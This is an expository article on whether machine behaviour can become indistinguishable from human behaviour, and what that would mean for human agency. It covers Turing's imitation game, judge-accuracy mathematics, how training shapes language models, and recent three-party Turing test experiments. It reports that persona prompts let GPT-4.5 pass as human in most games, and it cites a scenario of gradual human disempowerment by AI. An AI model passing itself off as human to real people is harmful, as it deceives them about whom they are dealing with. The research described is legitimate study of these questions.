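# Whether human and machine behaviour can become indistinguishable, and what that would mean for human agency

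## What it means for human and machine behaviour to be indistinguishable

A machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's when nobody can tell the two apart more reliably than by guessing. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing, and it is now part of a common prediction about artificial intelligence (AI), which is that machines' behaviour will become indistinguishable from people's and that people will then have little to do but watch the machines act.

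Whether a machine can pass as a person is separate from whether it takes over people's work or decisions. A program could pass for a person in an online forum for years without doing either. The combine harvester took over the work of many farmhands without behaving like a person, and a program that approves or refuses loans replaces a bank officer's judgement whether or not it can hold a conversation. Evidence about whether machines can be told apart from people therefore does not show whether people are losing control.

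### The imitation game

The best-known test of whether a machine can pass for a human is based on a parlour game. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. In the game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The machine therefore has to succeed only about as often as a man pretending to be a woman. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the version now called the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and must say which is which.

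Turing's imitation game is played in writing, so it doesn't penalise a machine for lacking skin or a voice, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. In one of the sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds, and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine built for the game to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. He also granted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking, but so differently from a person that it would do badly in the game. Failure therefore would not prove that a machine cannot think, although success would count in its favour.

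The paper also forecasts that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Chatbots of the 2020s have reached that mark in experiments, but an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the two apart to some degree, since guessing gives 50 per cent. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, points out that true indistinguishability means 50 per cent, and that it differs from misidentification, where judges regularly take the machine for the human. If judges pick the machine as the human in 80 per cent of tests, their answers still carry a good deal of information, because anyone who reversed them would be right 80 per cent of the time.

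### What a claim has to name

The claim that a chatbot is indistinguishable from a person is incomplete unless it specifies who the judge is, through what channel the judge observes the behaviour, how long the encounter lasts, and which people the machine is imitating. Changing any of these can make a true claim false.

Judges may be laypeople, experts or programs. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which Kabbach quotes, Turing said he wanted a jury "who should not be expert about machines". He wanted each jury to judge many times, sometimes with a real man in the machine's place, so that jurors couldn't answer "machine" every time without thinking. A program can calculate how predictable each word in a paragraph is and average the results, which readers can't do by eye, so it may detect a machine-written text that many readers took for human.

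Human and machine behaviour can be compared through text, voice, choices in a game or the movement of a body. Success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. A chatbot that passes in writing, for example, may be unable to speak.

How hard it is for a machine to pass as human depends on which humans it is compared with. The easiest target is to behave as some person might. Behaving like an average person is harder. Kabbach argues that Turing had this target in mind, and that a machine can miss it by being too good, for example by never misspelling a word. He infers that chatbots built to be correct are unlikely to pass consistently. Later tests put that prediction in doubt, but the distinction between the two targets doesn't depend on it. Imitating one particular person is harder still, at least when the judge knows that person well, such as a daughter who has read her father's messages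 for twenty years. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) makes the same point with pictures. "Human" might mean Claude Monet, the impressionists as a group, or students in a class on painting like them, and a machine can be undetectable against one of these and obvious against another.

The length of the encounter takes some arithmetic to explain, and the arithmetic also gives a limit on what any judge can do.

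### The best any judge can do

Imagine a list of every reply that could come up in a test, with the probability that a person gives it and the probability that the machine does. Now choose some group of replies, add up the machine's probabilities for the group, and subtract the person's. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference that any choice of group can produce. With $M$ for the machine and $H$ for the human,

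$$TV = \max_S \,[M(S) - H(S)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|.$$

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no reply ever comes from both.

*Lecture 11*, a set of course notes on probability distributions, ties this distance to guessing by way of a game. Alice tosses a fair coin in secret. On heads she draws a sample from one distribution, on tails from the other, and Bob sees the sample and guesses the coin. Put a machine and a person in place of the two distributions, and Bob is the judge. His best policy is to say "machine" whenever the reply is one that the machine gives more often than people do. Call that group of replies $S$. When the machine is replying he is right with probability $M(S)$, and when a person is replying, with probability $1 - H(S)$. The odds are even, so his accuracy is

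$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - H(S)) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{TV}{2}.$$

No judge, however expert, can do better than this. At TV = 0 the best judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and at TV = 1 the best judge is always right. Suppose half of all people asked "How are you?" answer "fine" and half answer "tired", while the machine answers "fine" 70 per cent of the time and "tired" 30 per cent. The distance is 0.2. A judge who says "machine" on hearing "fine" and "person" on hearing "tired" is right about the machine 70 per cent of the time and about a person 50 per cent of the time. The average is 60 per cent, the maximum possible under the rule. Both answers are ordinary, so a machine can sound human in every sentence and still be distinguishable by how often it gives each answer.

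Real judges may fall well short of the limit. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), which reports Turing-like tests in language and vision, scores them on the same scale. It takes the share of humans whom judges correctly call human and the share of machines they correctly call machines, and averages the two, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is certain detection. Scores of this kind are lopsided as evidence. A reliable score of 0.7 proves a distance of at least 0.4, because no judge could do so well with less. A score of 0.5 shows only that these judges found nothing, and better ones might. (In the three-party game the judge sees both respondents at once. The rule still holds, but the distance is then between the two possible seatings, machine as X or machine as Y.)

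The rule also works only when humans and machines are equally likely. If 95 of every 100 messages in an inbox come from machines, a judge who answers "machine" every time is right 95 per cent of the time without reading any of them. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Helm and colleagues note that a company will not want to treat a customer as a machine, while a government office guarding against fraud worries more about letting a machine through. A single accuracy figure does not show which of these mistakes a judge is making.

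Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, observes that many observations can count as one draw from a larger distribution, so the same rule covers a single reply and a year of correspondence. The distance between the human and machine distributions can grow as replies accumulate. If each reply from the machine that says "fine" too often is independent of the last, the best judge is right 60 per cent of the time after one reply, about 74 per cent after ten, and about 98 per cent after a hundred. Tulsiani also shows that telling a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is higher by ε, with 90 per cent reliability on each, takes at least 8/(25ε²) tosses. A habit that differs by one percentage point would therefore take at least 3,200 observations to detect with that reliability, and halving the difference would quadruple that number. These numbers are only a guide, because real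 replies depend on one another and on what the judge asks, but a machine that nobody can spot in five minutes may be easy to spot over a year.

*Lecture 11* includes the data processing inequality, which means that applying the same filter to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. A written transcript is a filter on a spoken conversation. So if nobody can detect a machine from the full recording, nobody can detect it from the transcript either, but a machine that passes in the transcript may still be detected when it speaks. For the same reason, the teleprinter in the original game could not have made the machine easier to detect.

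### Language models and AI agents

Large language models are the machines that now come closest to passing as human in writing. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a text, and they write by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Nobody gives them rules of conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. They then refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

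An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Typically, it combines a language model with software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, so that it can make a plan, carry out a step and use the result in the next. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. The AI company OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its rival Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Chatbots that only answer questions bear mainly on the first half of the prediction, that machines will pass as people, while agents that buy, book and write software bear on the second half, whether or not they sound human.

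### Three senses of human agency

The second half of the prediction says that people will lose their agency, and the word has at least three meanings.

One sense of agency is personal control, a person's ability to form their own judgements and intentions and carry them out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agency in similar terms. They also sort AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They argue that developers choose the role. Capability alone does not make the user an observer, because even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action.

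Collective influence is people's shared power to shape their economy, culture and government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as the practical ability to use institutions to set important objectives, challenge decisions and revise how AI is governed. On that account, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

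The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. This feeling does not always match what a person actually caused. Someone who presses a button just as a timer switches on a light may feel sure that they switched it on, and someone whose vote decided an election may feel that it made no difference.

In a scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people stay well off through investments or government payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. A person in that world could keep one kind of agency and lose another. Suppose a woman there decides to move to the coast and learn the cello, and does both. Her personal control is intact, and probably greater than her grandmother's was. But no employer needs her work, and she and her neighbours have lost their collective influence over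 what the economy produces and for whom. She may not notice, because everything she chooses for herself still happens, so her sense of agency survives too. Conversely, a warehouse worker who must follow a scheduling program at every step has very little personal control during a shift, but may belong to a union and an electorate that could ban the program next year.

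## Whether a machine can in principle match human behaviour, and how language models learn to

A machine would match a person perfectly if the total variation distance between the distributions of their replies were zero. Philosophers have disputed since the seventeenth century whether any machine could do this. Most of their objections are about a machine that follows rules somebody wrote for it. Language models learn from human writing instead, so some of the objections seem to apply differently to them.

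### The case that some program could do it

The usual argument starts from the brain, which takes in signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles. If a computer can in principle work out the outgoing signals from the incoming ones, then some program behaves as the person does. The program exists in the mathematical sense even if nobody ever finds it.

Turing's argument about computers starts with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Given a full table of such a machine's states, a digital computer can predict what the machine will do. With enough memory and speed, the computer could take the machine's place in the imitation game without the interrogator being able to tell. Turing called digital computers universal because one computer can do this for every discrete-state machine, with a new program for each.

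Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error about the size of a nerve impulse entering a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse leaving it. He responded with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would type when asked for the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then find the two machines very hard to tell apart. Similarly, a machine imitating a person needs only to give each reply about as often as she would, without predicting exactly what she will say next.

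Turing was less sure by 1951, when he suggested in a radio talk that quantum mechanics might make it impossible to simulate a physical brain. Hodges recounts this in an essay printed beside French (2012), *Dusting off the Turing test*. If a physical brain can't be simulated, the argument from the brain fails.

For written conversation, however, a much weaker premise is enough. An exchange of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can take only a finite number of forms, about $10^{1431}$. A table could therefore list, for every possible opening of such an exchange, the probabilities of what a given person would type next, to any number of decimal places. A computer with this table and a source of random numbers would be indistinguishable from that person in any exchange of that length, whatever physics governs her brain. (The philosopher Ned Block used a similar lookup-table machine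 to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence.) Nobody could build the table, because the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The main doubt for text is therefore whether anyone can find a matching program small enough to run.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing answered an objection known as the argument from the informality of behaviour. It holds that people are not machines, because machines follow rules and no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both appear together.

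Turing agreed that no set of rules can tell people what to do in every situation, but he rejected the conclusion that people therefore can't be machines. A rule of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", is something a person can know and follow. A law of behaviour is a natural fact about the human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Laws of behaviour could determine everything people do even if they have no complete set of rules of conduct. Observation can't establish that such laws don't exist, because no search is ever long enough to rule them out. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program followed strict laws, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

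Even if outsiders cannot recover so small a program from its replies, they may still be able to copy people by watching them, because human talk is far more regular. The program in the example can scramble numbers so thoroughly that one answer is no help in guessing the next. A listener, however, can often finish a sentence from its first half, and what one person says at a funeral is much like what others say. A learning program can pick up these regularities from examples, including examples of drivers at broken traffic lights, without anyone stating a rule. The objection does concern behaviour, but it counts against programs that people write by hand.

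### Questions that call for a body

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that a judge could always catch a computer that had not lived a human life. The judge polls some people in advance, puts the same questions to both candidates, and names as human whichever comes closer to the poll's averages. Some questions rely on timing, because people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Others ask for ratings, such as how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, how good "Flugly" is as the name of a child's teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French called such questions subcognitive because he thought the answers came from a web of largely unconscious associations built up over a lifetime. "Flugly" calls up "ugly", but also "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a bear and not a film star. A being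 exactly like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with bicycles and long trousers, and French thought a typed test would expose it.

Like Turing, French did not think that failing the Turing test proved a machine was stupid. He argued that the test detects only human intelligence, and illustrated this with a parable. Two philosophers on an island where only seagulls fly agree that something counts as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail their test. French also allowed that someone might in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries, so his claim is only about computers that lack such experiences.

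In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried to show that text alone could supply the associations. His program sent queries to a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, it counted the pages where the two terms appeared close together and divided by the number of pages that mentioned radios. Because "Flugly" was too rare to count, he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". On a scale of 1 to 10, the name scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order French had given.

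The method did badly on fresh questions. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) had 26 students rate lawyers as various things, and the students gave the highest ratings to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's program ranked slimeballs last, just below kangaroos. Its ratings of first names for a father and for a mother were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, because the words "father" and "mother" tend to appear near each other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly.) French and Labiouse also described a strategy that would work against better programs, in which a judge with access to the program before the test tries every question on it and keeps only the ones it fails.

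By 2012 French had become more open to the possibility. He asked readers to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to part each of the other pairs of fingers, and he asked whether a computer without hands could say what happens. He granted that someone had almost certainly tried it and might well have posted the result online. He also granted that a machine with recordings of what millions of people see and hear might form associations close enough to ours to pass for human.

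Language models can be used to test how much of people's sensory and bodily experience comes through in text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words using the same instructions as human raters. Both models' ratings of whether a word's meaning is good or bad correlated with people's at more than 0.90. For ratings of how far a word involves the feet and legs, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. GPT-4, which unlike GPT-3.5 had learned from images as well as text, improved most on ratings connected with sight, where the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. This fits the idea that developers can make up for a missing sense with data, but OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, so the images may not be the whole cause.

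Free association is closer to what French had in mind, and models do much worse at it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract nouns and asked what came to mind. They sorted the answers into types, such as bodily sensation, emotion and verbal association, and compared the mix for each word with people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. When the researchers instead asked for ratings on named qualities such as emotion or colour, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. The models can evidently report many of these associations on request, but they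 do not bring them up unasked the way people do.

A judge could use that gap, though less easily than the figure of 0.97 suggests, because the figure describes group averages and the judge meets one person, whose answers will differ from the average. Once a machine has learned the averages, French's scoring rule will also favour it over a human, because its answers will be closer to the averages than any single person's. Further training can narrow the gap too. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training a model on a portion of people's sensory ratings substantially improved the model's own ratings. French's objection does identify a real and measurable difference in behaviour, but the evidence does not show that the difference is permanent.

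### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a similar result about computers. For any computer that answers yes-or-no questions, even one with unlimited memory, there is some question about a machine related to it in a certain way that the computer will answer wrongly or never answer.

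The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer program. Suppose a mathematician can prove exactly what some program can prove. Gödel's method then yields a statement that the program, if consistent, cannot prove. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true, so she can do something the program cannot. The same reasoning applies to every program, so they concluded that she is not a program.

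The argument is weak where it claims that she can see the statement is true. She can see only that it is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove this conditional too. Nobody could tell by inspection whether a program as complicated as a mathematician's reasoning is consistent. Turing, replying to an earlier form of the argument, noted that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. A person who beats one machine in this way also hasn't beaten every machine, because another may answer the question that the first could not.

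Even a sound version of the argument would be of little use to a judge. The judge would need the machine's complete program to construct the question that would expose it, and that question would be immensely long. The human in the other room would probably reply that he had no idea, and the machine could give the same answer. Gödel's theorem is about the limits of what a system can ever prove, which is far more than a Turing test can sample in an afternoon of typing. Penrose later proposed that the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. If true, this would defeat the argument from the brain, but not the one from the finite table.

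### The argument from complexity

René Descartes thought that reason serves in every kind of situation, while each part of a machine would suit only one. He concluded, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, that no machine could in practice have enough parts "to make it act in all the contingencies of life". Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a mathematical version of this argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a human being, like the weather, is a complex system. Its parts affect one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its past alters how it will respond. In their view, computers can run only mathematical models, and no existing model predicts such systems accurately enough to emulate them. They apply this to conversation, arguing that every conversation depends on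 the speakers' histories and intentions. Past conversations are therefore not a fair sample of future ones, and a program that learns from them will not be ready for what people say next.

Predicting what a system will do is harder than imitating it convincingly. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next year, but a simple program can invent a day's weather for Leeds that a meteorologist would accept. A judge in a Turing test has no record of what the person would have said, and can only ask whether a person might give that reply. The claim that no model predicts people is therefore a weak objection to the idea that a machine could pass the test.

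The claim about changing samples is stronger. People coin new words and talk about yesterday's match, and a model that stopped learning last spring will miss both. Some gap between models and people will therefore remain at any given moment. But the argument does not establish how large the gap is, and developers can narrow it by retraining the model or giving it access to the news. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that machines would not master human conversation has held up poorly now that chatbots pass short written tests.

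Other well-known objections concern understanding rather than behaviour. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. A machine could satisfy every judge and still fail that condition. *Language writ large*, an essay on ChatGPT, similarly grants that such programs' output is often indistinguishable from a person's, but maintains that they lack the sensory and bodily contact through which people connect words to things. French started from the same lack but predicted that it would show in a machine's answers, so experiments can test his objection.

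### What training minimises

Turing estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program for the imitation game by hand. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and the teaching to produce human fallibility without special effort. Language models fit this description fairly well, though they learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

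After each guess, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the piece a person actually wrote, and takes the negative logarithm. This number is the model's surprise. It is 0 if the model was certain of the right piece and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the model to make the average surprise over human text as small as possible. The average is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts. With $H(x)$ for the probability that a person writes $x$ and $M(x)$ for the model's,

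$$-\sum_x H(x)\ln M(x) \;=\; -\sum_x H(x)\ln H(x) \;+\; \sum_x H(x)\ln\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}.$$

The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable people are even to someone who knows all the probabilities. Training cannot reduce it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are the same as people's. A model therefore minimises the cross-entropy by copying the human probabilities exactly.

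The machine in the earlier example answers "How are you?" with "fine" 70 per cent of the time and "tired" 30 per cent, while people are evenly split. The entropy of the human answers is 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The machine's cross-entropy is 0.780, so the divergence is 0.087. Training on human answers would push "fine" down towards 50 per cent, because the 70/30 split, compared with an even one, adds more to the cross-entropy with each "tired" than it removes with each "fine".

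A perfect learner would thus be indistinguishable from people in text, but real models have limited size and limited data. They also approach the probabilities of whoever wrote the training text, which includes encyclopaedias and product listings as well as conversations. Developers cannot calculate the remaining gap from the training results, which give only the sum of that gap and the entropy of human writing, because nobody knows the entropy exactly. How a developer draws replies from the model also matters. If the machine in the example always gave its most likely answer, it would say "fine" every time, and its total variation distance from people would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

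### Why assistants sound less like people

Few users talk to the model this training produces, which developers call the base model. Developers train it further to make an assistant. People who rate its replies prefer polite, complete and correct ones, which are not the replies people most often give one another. Many people asked for the capital of Australia would say Sydney, and some would ignore the question.

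A common form of this further training rewards the model for replies that raters like and penalises it for moving far from the base model. If $r(x)$ is the reward for a reply and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is to give replies with probabilities proportional to

$$M(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model has learned to say "fine" and "tired" equally often, exactly as people do, and raters like a cheerful assistant enough to make the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ nine times larger for "fine" than for "tired". The trained assistant then says "fine" 90 per cent of the time. Its divergence from people rises from zero to 0.51 nats, and a judge can tell it from a person 70 per cent of the time after a single reply. This difference arises because the developers trained the assistant to give replies that raters prefer, not because it failed to learn how people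 talk.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in three families of models whose base versions are public. The researchers assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and calculated each model's average surprise at the responses, the same quantity that training minimises. In one task people had to say whether a string of letters was an English word, and one participant wrongly rejected "seaplane". The surprise at that answer is higher for a model that predicts correct answers than for one that predicts occasional mistakes.

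In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version given further training. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason step by step. By the usual convention even 0.2 is small, but the gap has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting closer to people. The gap was widest in tasks about language and reasoning.

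After training, the models' favourite answer matched the most common human answer less often than before. Training had therefore changed some of their favourites, and had not simply made them give people's favourite answer too often. These results concern choices in experiments and do not show how a chatbot will fare in conversation, but they count against the assumption that each new assistant will be more like a person than the last.

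A persona prompt, which instructs a model to speak as a particular kind of person, moves an assistant part of the way back towards the varied human writing its base model learned from. The assistant keeps much of what the base model learned, so an instruction to write as a bored nineteen-year-old who types in lower case makes that style more probable. Chatbots with such prompts have done much better in Turing tests, though an expert quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* remarked that they pass by hiding their fluency. The prompt does not change the model's internal settings, so the assistant's habits may return in situations the instructions do not cover.

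Describing an individual person to a model seems to help much less. Binz and colleagues gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details where available, and tested whether this helped predict that participant's responses. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Training on human behaviour did help. Centaur, a model tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were new to it. Developers could therefore probably make a model more human-like if they wanted to.

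### How small differences add up

Cross-entropy training reduces the KL divergence, and the accuracy of the best judge depends on the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$TV \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL}, \qquad \text{so the best judge's accuracy is at most } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL}.$$

For the machine that says "fine" 70 per cent of the time, this gives a limit of 60.4 per cent after one reply, and the true figure is 60 per cent.

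The KL divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences of its messages, each conditioned on the messages before it. A model far better than that machine might have a divergence of only 0.001 nats per message. Over five messages this adds up to 0.005 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the best judge to 52.5 per cent accuracy, barely above guessing. Over five hundred messages, the same model's divergence reaches 0.5 nats, and the limit rises to 75 per cent.

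These figures are upper limits, and the best judge may do worse. Two machines can both have a divergence of 0.001. One has a mild habit of saying "fine" 52.2 per cent of the time where people say it 50 per cent. The other copies people exactly except for a rare slip, once in a thousand messages on average, when it writes something no person ever would. If each message is independent of the rest, the best possible judge does as follows.

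| Messages | Pinsker ceiling | Mild habit | Rare slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5% | 52.1% | 50.2% |
| 50 | 57.9% | 56.3% | 52.4% |
| 500 | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 84% | 93% |

At 2,000 messages the ceiling reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer rules anything out. Human judges would also score below the figures in the last two columns, since hardly anyone counts how often a correspondent uses a word such as "fine".

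The figure of 0.001 also depends on what the judge asks. A model may be that close to people in small talk and much further away when asked to free-associate about justice. A judge who follows the advice of French and Labiouse and asks only questions the machine is bad at raises the divergence per message and so needs fewer messages.

### Drift

In its basic training, a language model continues text that people wrote, but in use it also continues from its own earlier words. If it writes something slightly odd, it then has to continue from that, and it may have seen little human writing that follows such text. Its next guess is therefore less reliable, and another oddity becomes more likely. Language models sometimes fall into repeating a phrase in this way, because each repetition makes another one more probable to the model.

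The Pinsker ceiling applies to whole transcripts, so it still holds under drift as long as the divergence stays at 0.001 per message throughout human conversations of the same length. That condition may fail if the training text contains few long conversations. Drift does make the difference easier to see. About 39 per cent of the rare-slip machine's 500-message conversations contain a slip, and usually only one. If the machine never recovered from its first slip, the same 39 per cent of conversations would each contain about 250 strange messages on average. This wouldn't help a perfect judge, for whom one impossible message is already proof, but an ordinary reader who would skim past one strange message is very unlikely to miss 250.

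Developers can reduce drift by training a model on its own replies, so that it learns to recover from errors in them. Training by reward does this, because the model writes the replies that earn the rewards. But this training also makes assistants sound less like ordinary people talking, so it may reduce drift while making the machine easier to recognise from its first message.

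## Whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation

In short typed conversations, ordinary judges cannot reliably tell the best chatbots from people if the chatbots have been told what sort of person to be. There is much less evidence about long conversations, speech, and judges who already know the person the machine is imitating.

### From ELIZA to GPT-4

Chatbots fooled a few people long before they could hold a real conversation. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, followed simple rules, mostly turning a user's statements back into questions as a psychotherapist might. In 1972 Kenneth Colby and colleagues built PARRY, a chatbot that imitated a paranoid patient. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) counts its trials as an early version of the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots, began in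 1991 with both a limited and an unrestricted version of the test. *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) reported that Elbot held the world record, having convinced 3 of 12 interrogators. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced about a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge.

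Language models first did well in an easier version of the Turing test, the two-party test, where the judge talks to one respondent and says whether it is human. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested GPT-4 and found that, with their best prompt, judges called it human in 49.7 per cent of games, according to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites a figure of 54 per cent from a later experiment. However, 50 per cent has no special meaning in a two-party test, because a judge who sees one respondent at a time can lean towards "human" or "machine" for everybody. In the earlier experiment, judges called real people human 66 per cent of the time.

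A three-party Turing test removes that problem because the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and knows that exactly one of them is human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so random guessing would give it a win rate of 50 per cent. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models as the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

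### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first chatbots to pass a three-party test. *PNAS* published it in May 2026, with the same win rates and a further experiment using longer games.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, who tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The judge exchanged messages with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The software delayed each of the machine's replies according to the length of the messages,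 since an instant answer would have given it away. The median conversation with a witness ran to eight messages, about four of them from the witness.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, which was included to check whether the judges were paying attention. The basic prompt told a language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also included the instructions given to the human players, recent news, and local details such as which psychology courses were running. The persona prompt added the character of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rates over 1,023 games were as follows.

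| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, significantly more than half in both groups. With only the basic prompt, it did not significantly beat ELIZA, a program some sixty years older, in either group.

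ELIZA's poor score matters because a pass in this test is partly a null result. If judges had clicked at random, every machine would have won half its games and passed. But the judges picked the human in 77 per cent of the games against ELIZA, so they were evidently trying and could tell a person from a weak machine.

In the third experiment, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games that each ran the full fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona to GPT-5. It won 59 per cent of its games, only just significantly more than half. Llama won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

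### What judges asked, and what gave machines away

Most judges in the five-minute games chatted instead of setting the sums and chess problems Turing had imagined. They made small talk about jobs or daily activities in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. They tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the game's interface, in 13 per cent, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

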